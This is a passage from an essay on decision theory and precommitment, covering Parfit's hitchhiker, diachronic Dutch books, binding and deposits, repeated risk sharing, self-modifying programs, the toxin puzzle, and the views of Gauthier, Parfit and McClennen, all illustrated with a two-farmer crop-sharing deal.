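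Ignorance would help the hitchhiker even less. He would have to decide about the $1,000 without knowing whether he had been rescued. An evidential decision theorist would then pay, since his paying would be a good sign that the driver had picked him up. Schwarz describes a similar case, in which an agent facing Newcomb's problem may look inside the opaque box before choosing, and the predictor has taken this into account. An evidential decision theorist should decline to look, because if she looks she will take both boxes whatever she sees, and so should expect to find the opaque one empty. A causal decision theorist in the hitchhiker's position wouldn't pay even if he didn't know whether he had been rescued, because paying now can't cause the rescue.

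He also can't avoid learning that he has been rescued, because he would notice the car, the shade and the glass of water before signing the cheque.

### An agent who doesn't trust herself

Neth argues that it can be rational to refuse free information even when no counterparty is involved. Good's proof assumes that the agent is certain she will update by conditionalisation, and few people have grounds for such confidence. Neth's example is Ann, who knows that a fair coin will land twice and can bet on the second toss, winning $1 or losing $2, or not bet at all. She may see the first toss before she decides. If she reasons correctly, seeing it will make no difference and she won't bet. But she thinks there is a small probability ε that she will fall for the gambler's fallacy and become 90% sure that the second toss will differ from the first. She would then make a bet on which she now expects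 to lose 50 cents on average. Seeing the first toss therefore has an expected cost of ε/2 dollars and no expected benefit.

In a second version, the coin may be biased, so the first toss is informative. Ann should still decline to see it if she thinks she has more than a 1/7 chance of reading too much into it. Neth thinks this explains some sensible habits, such as marking essays without knowing the students' names. He also proves that, under some further assumptions, any doubt about one's future updating makes free information harmful in some possible choice.

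Epstein, Noor and Sandroni (2008), in *Non-Bayesian updating*, model an agent with a similar weakness. She knows that a good signal will tempt her to treat it as better news than she now thinks it would be, so she may want to remove some of her later options. In their model an agent wants this only if she departs from conditionalisation.

Neither account fits the lucky farmer, because she reads the harvest correctly. Ann is guarding against a mistake, but the farmer would like to be unable to act on something true. She would like this because her neighbour responds to what she would do, and neither Ann nor the agent in the model has such a neighbour.

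### Keeping the old beliefs

Suppose the farmer looks into the full barn and keeps her probability of 1/2 that the crop has failed. She would then share, but only if she also thinks that her neighbour's side of the deal still depends on hers. In that case she compares 7.07 for keeping the deal with 5 for calling it off, as she did before the harvest. If she thinks he will keep his side regardless, she keeps her crop because she expects 8.54 from doing so.

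She doesn't have to be quite so stubborn. Calling off the deal is worth 10 times her probability that the crop is good, so she keeps it as long as she gives at least a 29% chance to the barn's being empty. One of the rules that Epstein and colleagues consider mixes old and new beliefs:

new belief = (1 − κ) × correct posterior + κ × old belief

The correct posterior here is 0, so after one look her probability of failure is κ/2, and she shares if κ is above about 0.59. But if κ is 0.7, for example, a second look lowers that probability from 0.35 to 0.245, and she breaks the deal. To keep it, she would have to avoid checking twice.

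But she also needs her beliefs for other decisions. If she kept her old probabilities, she would value the contents of her barn at no more than a sure income of 25, so she would sell a crop worth 100 to a merchant who offered 30. The hitchhiker would be even worse off. If he went on believing that he was in the desert and that only a man who pays gets out, he would pay the driver, but he would also pay the next motorist to take him to the town he was already in.

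A bookmaker can systematically exploit such an agent. Suppose the farmer will buy or sell any small bet at the price that her probabilities make fair. Before the harvest, the bookmaker sells her a ticket for 25 cents that pays 50 cents if her crop is good. If the crop fails, she has lost 25 cents. If it is good, she collects 50 cents but still thinks the chance of a good crop is 1/2, so she sells the bookmaker a ticket for 50 cents that pays $1 if the crop is good. She then owes him the $1. In total she has taken in $1 and paid out $1.25, so she loses 25 cents in this case too.

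A set of bets that each look fair to the agent but together guarantee her a loss is a Dutch book, and it is diachronic if she makes the bets at different times. The philosopher David Lewis found a way to make one against anybody who plans to update other than by conditionalisation, and Paul Teller first reported it in 1973. Let p be the probability of a hypothesis H given an observation E, and suppose that after seeing E the agent will give H some lower probability r. The bookmaker first sells her three tickets:

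- one that pays 1 if E and H are both true, at a fair price of p × P(E)
- one that pays p if E is false, at a fair price of p × (1 − P(E))
- one that pays p − r if E is true, at a fair price of (p − r) × P(E)

Together the tickets cost her p + (p − r) × P(E). If E is false, she gets back p. If E is true, she gets p − r from the last ticket, and the bookmaker then gives her r for a ticket that pays 1 if H is true. The first ticket she bought covers anything she owes on that one, so she again gets back p. Either way she loses (p − r) × P(E). If r is higher than p, the bookmaker takes the opposite side of each trade.

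For the farmer, p is 1 while r and P(E) are both 1/2, which gives the 25 cents. In Neth's example, a gambler who will give only a 10% chance to a second head after seeing a first one loses 0.4 × 0.5, or 20 cents. An agent who conditionalises has r equal to p, so she loses nothing, and Brian Skyrms showed in 1987 that no other diachronic Dutch book can be made against her either.

There is also an argument that doesn't involve money. Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalisation*, ask which updating rule an agent should expect to give her the best beliefs, and prove that under certain conditions it is conditionalisation alone. One way to score a belief is by the Brier score, which is the square of the distance between the probability and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0. Lower is better. If the agent holds probability x for H after observing o, her expected penalty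 is

P(H | o) × (1 − x)² + (1 − P(H | o)) × x²

which is smallest when x equals P(H | o). As in Brown's proof about expected utility, which *Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization* sets beside this one, a rule that does best after each observation does best overall. The farmer who keeps her 1/2 has a penalty of 0.25 whether her crop is good or bad. If she had conditionalised, it would be 0.

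A farmer who cared only about her income might not mind this, since the deal raises her expected utility by 2.07 and an accurate belief has no value to her in itself. She might also disregard the bookmaker if her district had none. The merchant is harder to dismiss, because almost every decision she makes about her crop depends on whether she thinks she has one.

### How much a sure loss proves

Neth doubts that every agent vulnerable to a diachronic Dutch book is irrational. He imagines Beatrice, who intends to conditionalise but thinks there is a 10% chance that she will commit the gambler's fallacy after seeing a head. A bookmaker who can tell how she updates can sell her three tickets for 52 cents and guarantee that she loses 2 cents, even if she conditionalises perfectly. Lewis would have called her irrational for not knowing how experience would change her beliefs. Neth replies that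 how she will update is a fact about the future, and a sensible person can be unsure of it.

He compares Beatrice to a homeowner who buys insurance. The homeowner is sure to lose something, since she pays the premium if there is no fire and still suffers some loss if there is one. Without insurance, she would probably lose nothing but might lose a great deal. Two of Beatrice's tickets pay out only if she fails to conditionalise. Without them, she would probably gain 2.5 cents but could lose as much as $1.375.

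This is a good reason not to treat every sure loss as proof of a mistake. But it gives little support to the farmer's plan to keep her old beliefs, because she intends to lapse, whereas Beatrice is protecting herself against a lapse she hopes to avoid.

Schwarz (2025) argues in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief* that present evidence alone shouldn't settle what an agent believes. Suppose you build an exact duplicate of yourself, with the same apparent memories, in duplicate surroundings. On many accounts of evidence, once the copy is switched on, you both have the same evidence about which of you is the original. If your beliefs must match your present evidence, you should now think there is about a 50% chance that you are the copy and so never went to school. Schwarz points out that you would then be open to a simple Dutch book. On Monday you pay 90 cents for a ticket that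 pays $1 if you once went to school. On Saturday, when the copy is finished, you sell the ticket back for 60 cents.

Schwarz thinks you should stay confident, because you learned nothing during the week that you would have considered relevant beforehand. Some philosophers object that what an agent should believe now can depend only on her present state of mind. Schwarz answers that rules of updating govern how a mind changes over time, so they must refer to its earlier state. If you see somebody put two apples into an empty box and then take one out, you should think one is left, and you can't work that out from the second event alone.

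So earlier beliefs do have some authority over later ones, but not in a way that helps the farmer. Schwarz's principle protects a belief only from information that the agent had regarded as irrelevant to it. Before the harvest, the farmer thought that looking in the barn would show her whether her crop was good, so if she respects her earlier beliefs after looking, she will conclude that it is. Forgetting what she saw would not help her either. Schwarz holds that an ideally rational agent never forgets, and even if the farmer did, she would still have the same reason to keep whatever was in the barn.

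A rational farmer can therefore refuse only in limited ways. She can decline to hear the news before signing, and she can exchange sealed halves with her neighbour, provided that each can see that the other hasn't peeked. Once she knows that her barn is full, she can't go back to 1/2 at will, and if she could, she would make worse decisions about everything else. She might try to use the old probability for the deal and the new one for everything else, but then she would still believe that her crop was good, and would only be choosing, in this one matter, as if she hadn't found out yet.

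## Can the agent tie its hands in advance?

Once her barn is full, the farmer can't go back to her old beliefs, but before the harvest she can change what will happen if she acts on her new ones. She might leave her ox with the miller and tell him to give it to her neighbour if she doesn't share. This is called binding, which means taking a step in advance that makes a later choice impossible or not worth making. It doesn't change her beliefs, her tastes or her way of choosing. When the harvest comes in, she shares because she would otherwise lose the ox.

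Economists have studied how people bind themselves since the mid-1950s. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, wrote about people like the reluctant saver, who value a pleasure more as it gets closer. Such a person can precommit, by closing off options or arranging a penalty for himself, or he can settle for the best plan that he will actually follow. Strotz took his annual salary over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have earned interest by taking it sooner. The farmers' tastes don't change, but they have the same choice. Without precommitting, the best plan that both would follow is to make no deal, which is worth 5 to each. Precommitting could gain each of them up to 2.07 more.

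Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, discussed people who bind themselves to influence somebody else. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows it. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000 in all, so he won't pay it, and a seller who sees the bet must take $16,000 or lose the sale.

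This buyer gains at the seller's expense, but binding oneself can also help both sides by making a promise believable. Schelling points out that corporations have a legal right to be sued. A firm needs this right before anyone will lend to it or sign a contract with it, even though the right looks like a burden once somebody sues.

People who have no court to enforce a deal may still be able to pledge something. Schelling imagines a kidnapper who would like to release his victim but fears that the victim will inform on him. If the victim has a guilty secret, he can confess it to the kidnapper. If not, he might create one by doing something shameful in front of him. Parfit's hitchhiker could hand the driver his passport until he paid. Losing the passport would have to be worse for him than paying the $1,000, and it should be useless to her so that she has no reason to keep it.

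### A deposit on the harvest

The lucky farmer can either share, which means giving up 50 and getting her ox back, or keep the 50 and lose the ox. The ox must therefore be worth at least 50, and more than 50 for her to prefer sharing. Her neighbour has to leave a deposit too, because neither of them knows beforehand who will be lucky.

The deposit also means that he doesn't have to judge her character, only know what an ox is worth. Without a deposit, his chance of predicting her correctly had to be above about 0.63 for her to benefit from being a farmer who would share.

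Whether the ox holds her to the deal depends on who gets it if she breaks the deal. If the miller would keep it, she can offer him 10 to return it, since he gains nothing if she shares. She would then keep her whole crop and end up 40 better off than if she had shared. Schelling saw the same weakness in the house buyer's bet, since the seller could pay the third person a modest sum to cancel it. If the ox would go to the neighbour instead, she needs the neighbour's consent to get out of the deal, and he won't give it for less than the 50 she owes him.

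Another drawback of deposits is that a farmer can't plough with an ox while the miller holds it. The deal is still worth having as long as each farmer loses less than 25 this way, or half the value of the deposit. But a farmer who owns nothing worth 50 can't secure the full deal. She and her neighbour could agree on a smaller gift instead. A deposit of 10 secures a gift of 10, which raises each farmer's expected utility from 5 to 6.32. This increase is nearly two thirds of what the full deal would add.

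The harder problem is that the farmers can't foresee everything. If lightning burns down the lucky farmer's barn a week after the harvest, she has nothing to share and loses her ox as well. They could write an exception for fires, but they won't think of every accident, and each exception gives the lucky farmer another possible excuse for not sharing. Strotz thought that this kind of uncertainty was why people don't bind themselves more often. People will pay to keep their later choices open as well as to restrict them.

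### Neighbours who will meet again

Hume's explanation of promises suggests an easier way for the agent to tie its hands. Suppose the farmers face the same risk every year, and neither will ever again help a neighbour who has broken the deal. The lucky farmer gains 2.93 this year by keeping her crop, but then loses 2.07 in every later year, because she expects 5 instead of 7.07.

How much the later years matter to her depends on her discount factor, δ, which is the weight she gives to next year's utility compared with this year's. It can also allow for the chance that there won't be a next year. She keeps the deal if

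2.93 ≤ 2.07 × (δ + δ² + δ³ + …) = 2.07 × δ/(1 − δ)

which is true if δ is at least 2 − √2, or about 0.586. Most people are more patient than this from one year to the next. At a discount factor of 0.95, she would be giving up about 39 to gain 2.93.

This is a simple case of what economists call risk sharing under limited commitment. Kocherlakota (1993), in *Efficient Bilateral Risk Sharing without Commitment*, notes that many societies without insurance markets shared risk through gifts, although no "gift police" made anybody give. He proves that full sharing can last only if a person with the largest possible income values splitting evenly forever at least as much as keeping it all now and never sharing again. Full sharing fails in one of his examples, which is the farmers' deal on a smaller scale, with square-root utility and a discount factor of 0.5.

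Such impatient farmers can still insure each other by agreeing on a smaller gift, which the lucky farmer is less tempted to withhold.

| Gift from the lucky farmer | Each farmer's expected utility per year | Smallest discount factor that secures it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 7.07 | 0.59 |
| 36 | 7.00 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 6.71 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 6.32 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 5.47 | 0.10 |

At a discount factor of 0.5, the farmers can rely on a gift of 36 and lose almost nothing by it. The later article *Implications of Efficient Risk Sharing Without Commitment* (1996) also finds, more generally, that sufficiently patient people end up sharing risk fully, while the best arrangement for less patient people always leaves some risk unshared.

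The farmers could also combine the two devices. Kocherlakota notes that if one party can commit himself, full sharing is possible as long as the other gets a large enough part of the total. Suppose only the neighbour owns an ox to deposit, and the discount factor is 0.5. If they fix the first farmer's income at 56.25 a year and his at 43.75, she has just enough reason to stay in the deal without a deposit. His utility is then 6.61 a year, still well above the 5 he would expect without a deal.

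All this assumes that each farmer can see the other's harvest, that the crop won't keep until next year, and that the injured party never forgives. A farmer who could store grain would have less to fear from being on her own. Forgiveness weakens the deal too. Saunders (2007) studies risk sharing when the punishment for breaking a deal is milder than it could be, in *Sharing Risk Efficiently under Suboptimal Punishments for Defection*. If the farmers' quarrel would last only two years, the deal holds only if the discount factor is at least 0.79. If it would last one year, no amount of patience is enough, because a farmer would gain 2.93 by breaking the deal and lose at most 2.07.

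The deal also fails if the farmers know when their dealings will end. In the last year, the lucky one has no future help to lose, so she keeps her crop. Both can foresee this, so the lucky one in the year before has nothing to lose either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year, back to the first harvest. The deal can last only if another year is always likely enough. A neighbour who is about to sell up and move away may not share his crop, even if he always has before.

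Schelling suggests that people who will deal only once can imitate a long relationship by dividing the deal into small steps. Two people who have each agreed to give $1 million to the Red Cross might take turns giving a little at a time, so that neither risks more than one small payment. But two people who reasoned perfectly would apply the argument about last years to the last payment, and so never begin. The method therefore works only with people who don't reason that far, or who aren't sure that the other will. It can't help with a single harvest, because by then only one farmer has anything to give.

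### An agent that can rewrite itself

If a computer program could change its own code, it could bind itself without an ox or a long relationship. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) examines which changes a program would make if it followed causal decision theory.

Suppose somebody is about to copy the program and make it play against the copy. If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. The program can foresee that both will defect if it stays as it is. So before it is copied, it rewrites itself to cooperate with its copy, because the copy will inherit the change and each will then get 2.

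Now suppose that the program's first chance to rewrite itself comes after the copying. The copy has the same chance, but the program can no longer affect what the copy does. If the copy will cooperate with probability p, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 2p + 1. Defecting is worth more whatever p is, so the program leaves its code alone. The copy reasons in the same way, so both defect and each gets 1. The program has the same goal as it did before the copying, but it chooses differently because its choice no longer affects the copy's.

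The hitchhiker's case works similarly if the stranded traveller is such a machine. If the driver will inspect its code in an hour, rewriting itself to pay will get it rescued, and on Yudkowsky and Soares's figures the change is worth up to $999,000. If she inspected a copy last week and has already decided, the change can't affect whether it is rescued and could cost it $1,000. The machine will therefore make itself trustworthy only to people who form their forecast after the rewrite.

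Soares and Fallenstein think the limit is dangerous, because anybody with the program's original code could exploit it. In their example, a researcher has this code and can perfectly predict the program's actions. He can release a virus that will cost him and the program $150 million each unless the program pays him $100 million. He will release it only if he is confident that the program will pay. Before he decides, the program can rewrite itself so that it would refuse.

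The program would be better off if it were the kind of program that rewrites itself to refuse payment, since the researcher would foresee the refusal and keep the virus to himself. But he bases his forecast on the old code, and the program assumes it can't influence that forecast. If the virus is coming anyway, paying loses $100 million and refusing loses $150 million. So the program doesn't rewrite itself, and the researcher, having predicted this, releases the virus. If the program were sure that he expected it to pay, it would even give up $49 million to avoid being rewritten.

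According to causal decision theory, the program makes no mistake, since it can't change a forecast based on old code. But by the same theory, its designers would have preferred to build a program that refuses. They can't leave the repair to the program, because it will approve only the changes it still expects to benefit from at that point. An agent that already judged whole policies by its starting beliefs might not want to rewrite itself. Rewriting also has some of the drawbacks of a deposit. The other side must be able to check the new code, and the program may have bound itself to do something foolish in a case it didn't foresee.

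### Is the agent at fault if it can't bind itself?

If binding is so useful, perhaps the hitchhiker's way of choosing is sound and he dies only because he has nothing to pledge. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) defends a general view of this kind. One of its examples is Satan's apple, in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve. She may eat whatever she takes, but if she takes infinitely many pieces, she must leave the Garden of Eden.

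Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, retells the story with numbers. The pieces are worth 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1, and leaving the Garden is worth −10. Satan offers the pieces faster and faster and gets through them all in two minutes. Whatever Eve does about the other pieces, taking any given piece gives her more apple and can't turn a finite number of pieces into an infinite one. So she takes every piece and ends up with −9. She would have had 0 if she had refused them all, and almost 1 if she had stopped after a hundred.

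Arntzenius and colleagues agree that if Eve decides about all the pieces at once, she shouldn't take every one. She should choose some large finite number, although there is no best one. But they conclude that she is rationally required to take them all if she decides piece by piece and is sure that her present choice won't influence her later ones. Merely planning to stop after a million pieces wouldn't help, because once she had taken them, she would have a good reason to take one more.

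"Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding" imagines that Eve has infinitely many advisers, who sit in separate cubicles and each decide whether she takes one piece of the apple. Adviser 37 can't affect what the others do, so he serves her best by taking piece 37. None of the advisers makes a mistake, but together they take infinitely many pieces, which gets her thrown out of the Garden. At each moment, Eve is in the same position as one of the advisers. If she could bind herself at the start, she could take a million pieces and stay. The paper argues that she suffers because she can't bind herself, not because she is irrational.

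Meacham calls the general form of this defence the Binding Principle, which says that a bad result doesn't count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. He objects that this would excuse far too much. In Newcomb's problem, for example, evidential decision theorists take one box and usually leave with $1 million, while causal decision theorists take both and usually leave with $1,000. The evidential theorists ask the causal theorists why they aren't rich. One good answer is that evidential theorists end up poor in other cases. When both boxes are transparent, they also take both and usually find only $1,000.

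Arntzenius later devised another such case, which Meacham retells. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten baseball games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether she will win it. An evidential theorist who hears that she will win prefers the Red Sox bet, because it wins $2 rather than $1. If she hears that she will lose, she still prefers it, because it loses $1 rather than $2. She backs the Red Sox every time and can expect to lose $7 over the ten games. A causal theorist ignores the predictor, backs the Yankees, and can expect to gain $7.

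Under the Binding Principle, neither case counts against the evidential theorist. If she could bind herself, she would commit to taking one box before seeing the contents, and to betting on the Yankees before hearing from the predictor. But binding doesn't help a causal theorist if the predictor filled the boxes before she was born, so only she still has to explain why she isn't rich. Arntzenius and colleagues are causal decision theorists, so their principle would undermine a defence of their own theory.

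The Binding Principle would also help causal decision theory in another case. In a story by Reed Richter, a man is halfway between Damascus and Aleppo, an hour from each, and Death is waiting in whichever city Death predicted he would choose. Every step towards one city makes him more confident that Death is there, so if he follows causal decision theory he turns back. He wanders in the desert, thirsty and tired, until he has only just enough time to reach a city before nightfall, when jackals would eat him. Critics count this against causal decision theory. But he would immediately bind himself to walk to one city if he could, so under the Binding Principle this criticism would fail.

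Awkward consequences don't prove that a principle is false, and its defenders could accept them. Meacham's direct argument is that an Eve who can bind herself faces a different problem from an Eve who can't. If the man in the desert had a coin whose fall Death couldn't foresee, he could toss it to choose a city and survive half the time. He therefore has reason to want such a coin, but this doesn't show whether a theory gives good advice to a man without one. Meacham grants that a theory isn't to blame for a disaster that every rule would lead to, but he thinks some rules avoid these disasters without any binding.

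The hitchhiker's case supports Meacham. Suppose a second man is stranded in the desert, also with no passport or secrets to pledge, but he is the sort of man who would pay the driver anyway. She rescues him and leaves the first man behind, so the lack of anything to pledge can't be the whole explanation. Arntzenius and colleagues could still reply that the second man throws away $1,000 once he is in town, and was merely lucky to be someone who does that. They hold that rationality applies to single decisions, not to a series of them. Someone who accepts this has an answer to Meacham, but the answer no longer has much to do with whether agents can bind themselves.

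### Acting as one would have bound oneself to act

Meacham's own example of a rule that does without binding is what he calls cohesive decision theory. It uses strategies that specify an act for every combination of beliefs, utilities and options that the agent might have. The value of a strategy S is

CoEU(S) = Σ P₀(w : S) × U₀(w)

where P₀(w : S) is the probability of the possible world w by the agent's initial beliefs, on the supposition that she follows S, and U₀ is her initial utility function. She should always do what a strategy with the highest value prescribes for her present situation. There are causal and evidential versions, depending on how one makes the supposition.

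If the farmer's initial beliefs are those she held before the harvest, and her neighbour can read her perfectly, her best strategy is to share. So she looks into the barn, believes what she sees, and hands over half. Her new belief still matters, because she uses it to work out which part of the strategy applies.

A natural objection is that she should do what is reasonable by her present beliefs, not her old ones. Meacham replies that this begs the question if "reasonable" means maximising expected utility now. It is less clear which beliefs count as initial. The first ones she ever had seem arbitrary, and he prefers those she ought to have if she had no evidence. He also gives a variant that uses her present utilities and her present opinion of what her initial beliefs might have been.

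These rules also have odd results, as Meacham acknowledges. With transparent boxes, the evidential version has the agent leave behind $1,000 that it can see. It also has an alcoholic go to a bar she enjoys, even though she expects to start drinking there. The best strategy is to go and not drink, and the rule doesn't account for the chance that she won't stick to it. An agent that may malfunction later would have the same problem.

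Meacham's rule doesn't quite protect Eve either. No strategy is best for her, since she could always take one more piece, so the rule has to allow any strategy that comes close enough. Meacham claims only that it permits her to stop. But at every piece, some good strategy would have her take that piece and stop later, so she could obey the rule at each piece and still lose the Garden. The philosophers Michael Bratman, David Gauthier and Edward McClennen have proposed rules under which she must stop if she has planned or committed herself in advance to stopping. Meacham's rule doesn't require her to have planned anything. It would have the lucky farmer share even if she had never said she would, provided that her neighbour had relied on an accurate forecast that she would.

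## Is having agreed a reason to perform?

Suppose that the lucky farmer has nothing to deposit and will never deal with her neighbour again. But before the harvest, she decided to share and told him so. People ordinarily treat this as a reason to follow through. If someone asks why you are driving across town in the rain, "I said I would" may satisfy them. It is harder to see how having said so could move an agent who cares only about the future.

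### The toxin puzzle

Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, imagines a deal in which the agent only has to form an intention. A billionaire will pay you $1 million tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will detect whether you have the intention. If you do, you will be paid before it is time to drink, and you may keep the money even if you then change your mind.

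Most people would gladly be ill for a day for a million dollars. But by the afternoon, drinking can't affect whether you have the money. You know this tonight, so you expect not to drink. Planning to intend it now and change your mind in the morning doesn't help, because someone with that plan doesn't intend to drink. Kavka's contract also forbids you to bind yourself by hiring a hitman to kill you if you don't drink, seeing a hypnotist, or making a promise to somebody who would never release you from it.

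Kavka concludes that people can't intend whatever they like. An intention is a disposition to act that is based on reasons for acting, much as a belief is based on evidence. The million-dollar prize gives you a reason to intend to drink the toxin but no reason to drink it, so you have no basis for the intention. According to *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, most philosophers agree that an ordinary rational agent couldn't form this intention just by deciding to.

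The hitchhiker is in nearly the same position. The driver corresponds to the scanner, and paying the $1,000 corresponds to drinking the toxin. Hinchman (2017), in *What on Earth Was I Thinking?*, distinguishes the toxin case from ordinary temptation, in which a person expects her preferences to shift for a while.

Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, breaks Kavka's argument into steps and finds that its opponents mostly attack the step from "drinking won't affect the money" to "I will have no good reason to drink". They grant that nothing good will come of drinking, but they think you would have a backward-looking reason to drink, namely that you formed a rational intention and everything has turned out as you expected.

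### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

David Gauthier gave the best-known defence of the view that having agreed is a reason to perform, in his 1986 book *Morals by Agreement* and later papers. He contrasts a straightforward maximiser, who does whatever is best for her each time, with a constrained maximiser, who keeps fair agreements with people disposed to do the same. MacIntosh, in *Two Gauthiers?*, summarises the argument in two steps. First, it is rational to become a constrained maximiser, because that disposition brings the highest utility one can get in practice. Second, it is then rational to act on that disposition.

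The first step requires that other people can often tell which sort of person they are dealing with. The farmers' deal gives an idea of how often. Suppose that a fraction r of the farmers in a district are constrained and that each farmer meets one other at random. Two constrained farmers recognise each other with probability p and make the deal. A constrained farmer mistakes a straightforward one for her own kind with probability s, and then he cheats her. She expects 3.54 from such a deal and he expects 8.54. All other pairs make no deal, which is worth 5 to each. Then

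constrained: 5 + r × p × 2.07 − (1 − r) × s × 1.46

straightforward: 5 + r × s × 3.54

and the constrained farmer does better if p/s is above about 1 + 0.71/r. If half the district is constrained, she must recognise her own kind about 2.4 times as often as she falls for a cheat. If only a tenth is, the figure is about 8.1. So the disposition pays in a district where it is already common, and the first few honest farmers among cheats need to be excellent judges of character.

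Gauthier (1994) bases his argument in *Assure and Threaten* on how people deliberate. In his version of Hume's story of the two farmers, the one whose corn ripens first is about to retire to Florida, so he has no future dealings to protect. This farmer is a poor liar and his neighbour is a good judge of sincerity, so, like the hitchhiker, he will get help only if he can sincerely say that he will return it.

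An objector might say that the assurance gives the farmer some reason to help, but a weaker one than his reason to avoid a day's work. Gauthier answers that the farmer would know this when he gave the assurance, and so couldn't give it sincerely. The objector might then say that the assurance gives him a stronger reason this week than next week, but the farmer can foresee that too. It would be best for him to give a sincere assurance and then break it. Gauthier admits that a person can do both, but says that nobody can choose them together, because choosing to give a sincere assurance includes intending not to break it. The best course the farmer can choose is to give his word and keep it. Gauthier concludes that a way of deliberating is rational if using it makes one's life go best, counting everything it makes possible as well as the acts it leads to.

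Gauthier doesn't think that people should honour every assurance. His test is whether, at the time of performing, the agent expects to be better off by keeping her word than if she had never given it. Someone who promises to meet you tomorrow, forgetting that she needs the time to prepare for a vital interview, should therefore break the promise. But a buyer who offers $100 for something she could have bought for $50 should still pay the $100 if it is worth that much to her, since nobody would deal with a person who dropped every offer she later found too generous.

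| Agent | If the agent performs | If the agent had given no assurance | Result of the test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hume's first farmer | Corn harvested with help, minus a day's work | Corn harvested alone | Help the neighbour |
| Toxin drinker | $1 million and a day's illness | Nothing | Drink |
| Hitchhiker | 999,000 | 0 | Pay |
| Lucky farmer | 7.07 | 10 | Keep the crop |

The lucky farmer fails the test whatever the numbers, because the farmer who has to share is the one with the good crop, and she would always have been better off with no deal. Both farmers can see this beforehand, so by Gauthier's reasoning neither can give a sincere assurance. An insurer who has to pay for a fire is in the same position, since he would have done better not selling that policy.

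Finkelstein (2013), in *Pragmatic Rationality and Risk*, argues that theories like Gauthier's have this difficulty with risky assurances in general. Gauthier had noticed it only for threats, which can leave a person much worse off if they fail to deter anybody and have to be carried out. Finkelstein considers whether such theories could avoid the difficulty by counting a chance of benefit as a benefit in itself. This would be enough to justify sharing for the farmer, because her half-chance of receiving her neighbour's 50 was worth about 3.54 before the harvest, and she loses only 2.93 by sharing. But she cares about income, and the chance brought her none. To count it at 3.54 now, she has to keep valuing the deal by the probabilities she held before the harvest.

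### Rational irrationality

Derek Parfit denied that acting on a good disposition must be rational. *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (Parfit 2001) describes two people on a desert island who can read each other's intentions. One keeps threatening to set off a bomb to make the other his slave. The other makes himself disposed to ignore all threats, which should make threatening him pointless. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first man threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut.

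Gauthier at first held that it is rational to act on any disposition that one had good reason to acquire, and he accepted that the threat-ignorer should refuse to give up his coconut and die. He later added the condition that the agent must still have reason to think that acquiring the disposition made his life go better. Parfit then extended the example so that the disposition had once saved the man's life and a rescue party had just landed on the beach. The man's life has gone better because he ignores threats, so even on the revised view he should keep his coconut and be killed minutes before his rescue.

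Gauthier could say that it is rational to act on a disposition only while having it benefits the agent. This gives a sensible answer about the coconut, but it no longer supports keeping promises. Trustworthiness helps the hitchhiker while he is talking to the driver, but once he is in town, he would be better off if he could lose it briefly and avoid paying.

Parfit's other main example comes from Schelling. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly insane, so threats no longer work on him and the robber has no reason to stay. While the drug lasts, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Taking the drug was rational, but it is very hard to believe that burning the manuscripts is rational too. Gauthier replied that crazy behaviour helps to convince the robber that the man is insane. Parfit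 therefore supposes that the robber saw the man take the drug and knows what it does, so the burning achieves nothing.

Gauthier also argued that people would be better off if they believed his theory of rationality instead of the standard one. Parfit answers that this benefit wouldn't make the theory true. If a demon rewarded everybody who believed that rational people must wear pink bow ties, they would benefit from the belief, but it would still be false.

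Parfit finished his essay in 1994 and didn't take account of Gauthier's newest work. The burnt manuscripts may not count against a theory about how to deliberate, because a man who is out of his mind isn't deliberating in any useful way. Levy's objection does apply to that theory. Gauthier prefers intending to drink and then drinking to doing neither, because it has a better outcome. By the same standard, Levy argues, drinking is irrational, because it has a worse outcome than not drinking. Gauthier needs a reason to judge the act by the course it belongs to and not by its own outcome, and Levy can't find one in Gauthier's work.

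Gauthier grants that his opponents' position is consistent and doesn't claim to have proved his own, but he thinks it is a mistake to accept an account on which rational deliberation defeats its own aim when another account is available. Parfit agrees that people should make themselves trustworthy if they can, and only denies that keeping a costly promise is then rational. The driver will rescue a man who would pay, even if the man would think himself a fool for paying. Whether paying counts as rational makes a practical difference only to a man who can't become disposed to do what he believes is irrational. To survive, he has to believe something like Gauthier's theory, and Parfit points out that it isn't easy to believe something merely because it would be useful.

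### Resolute choice

Edward McClennen reached a similar conclusion by treating one person as a series of selves who can cooperate. Under resolute choice, the earlier self adopts a plan and the later self carries it out, even if she would choose differently if she were starting afresh. Resolute choice violates separability, the principle that the best choice at any point depends only on the part of the problem that still lies ahead. Fumagalli notes that people who deny that one can rationally intend to drink the toxin commonly assume a similar principle, that an agent must get the most she can from each point of choice onwards.

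Jaffray (2013), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, gives an example in which resoluteness is clearly profitable. Here it is with dollar amounts filled in. The urn is like Siniscalchi's, with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow, and the agent again dislikes unknown probabilities. She can take a ticket that pays a sure $1, plus $100 if a coin lands heads and the ball is black, or if it lands tails and the ball is yellow. The coin makes her chance of the $100 exactly 1/3. Or she can wait for the toss and then bet on a colour. A bet on red pays $100 if the ball is red. A bet on black after heads, or on yellow after tails, pays $100 if the ball is that colour, plus a sure $2.

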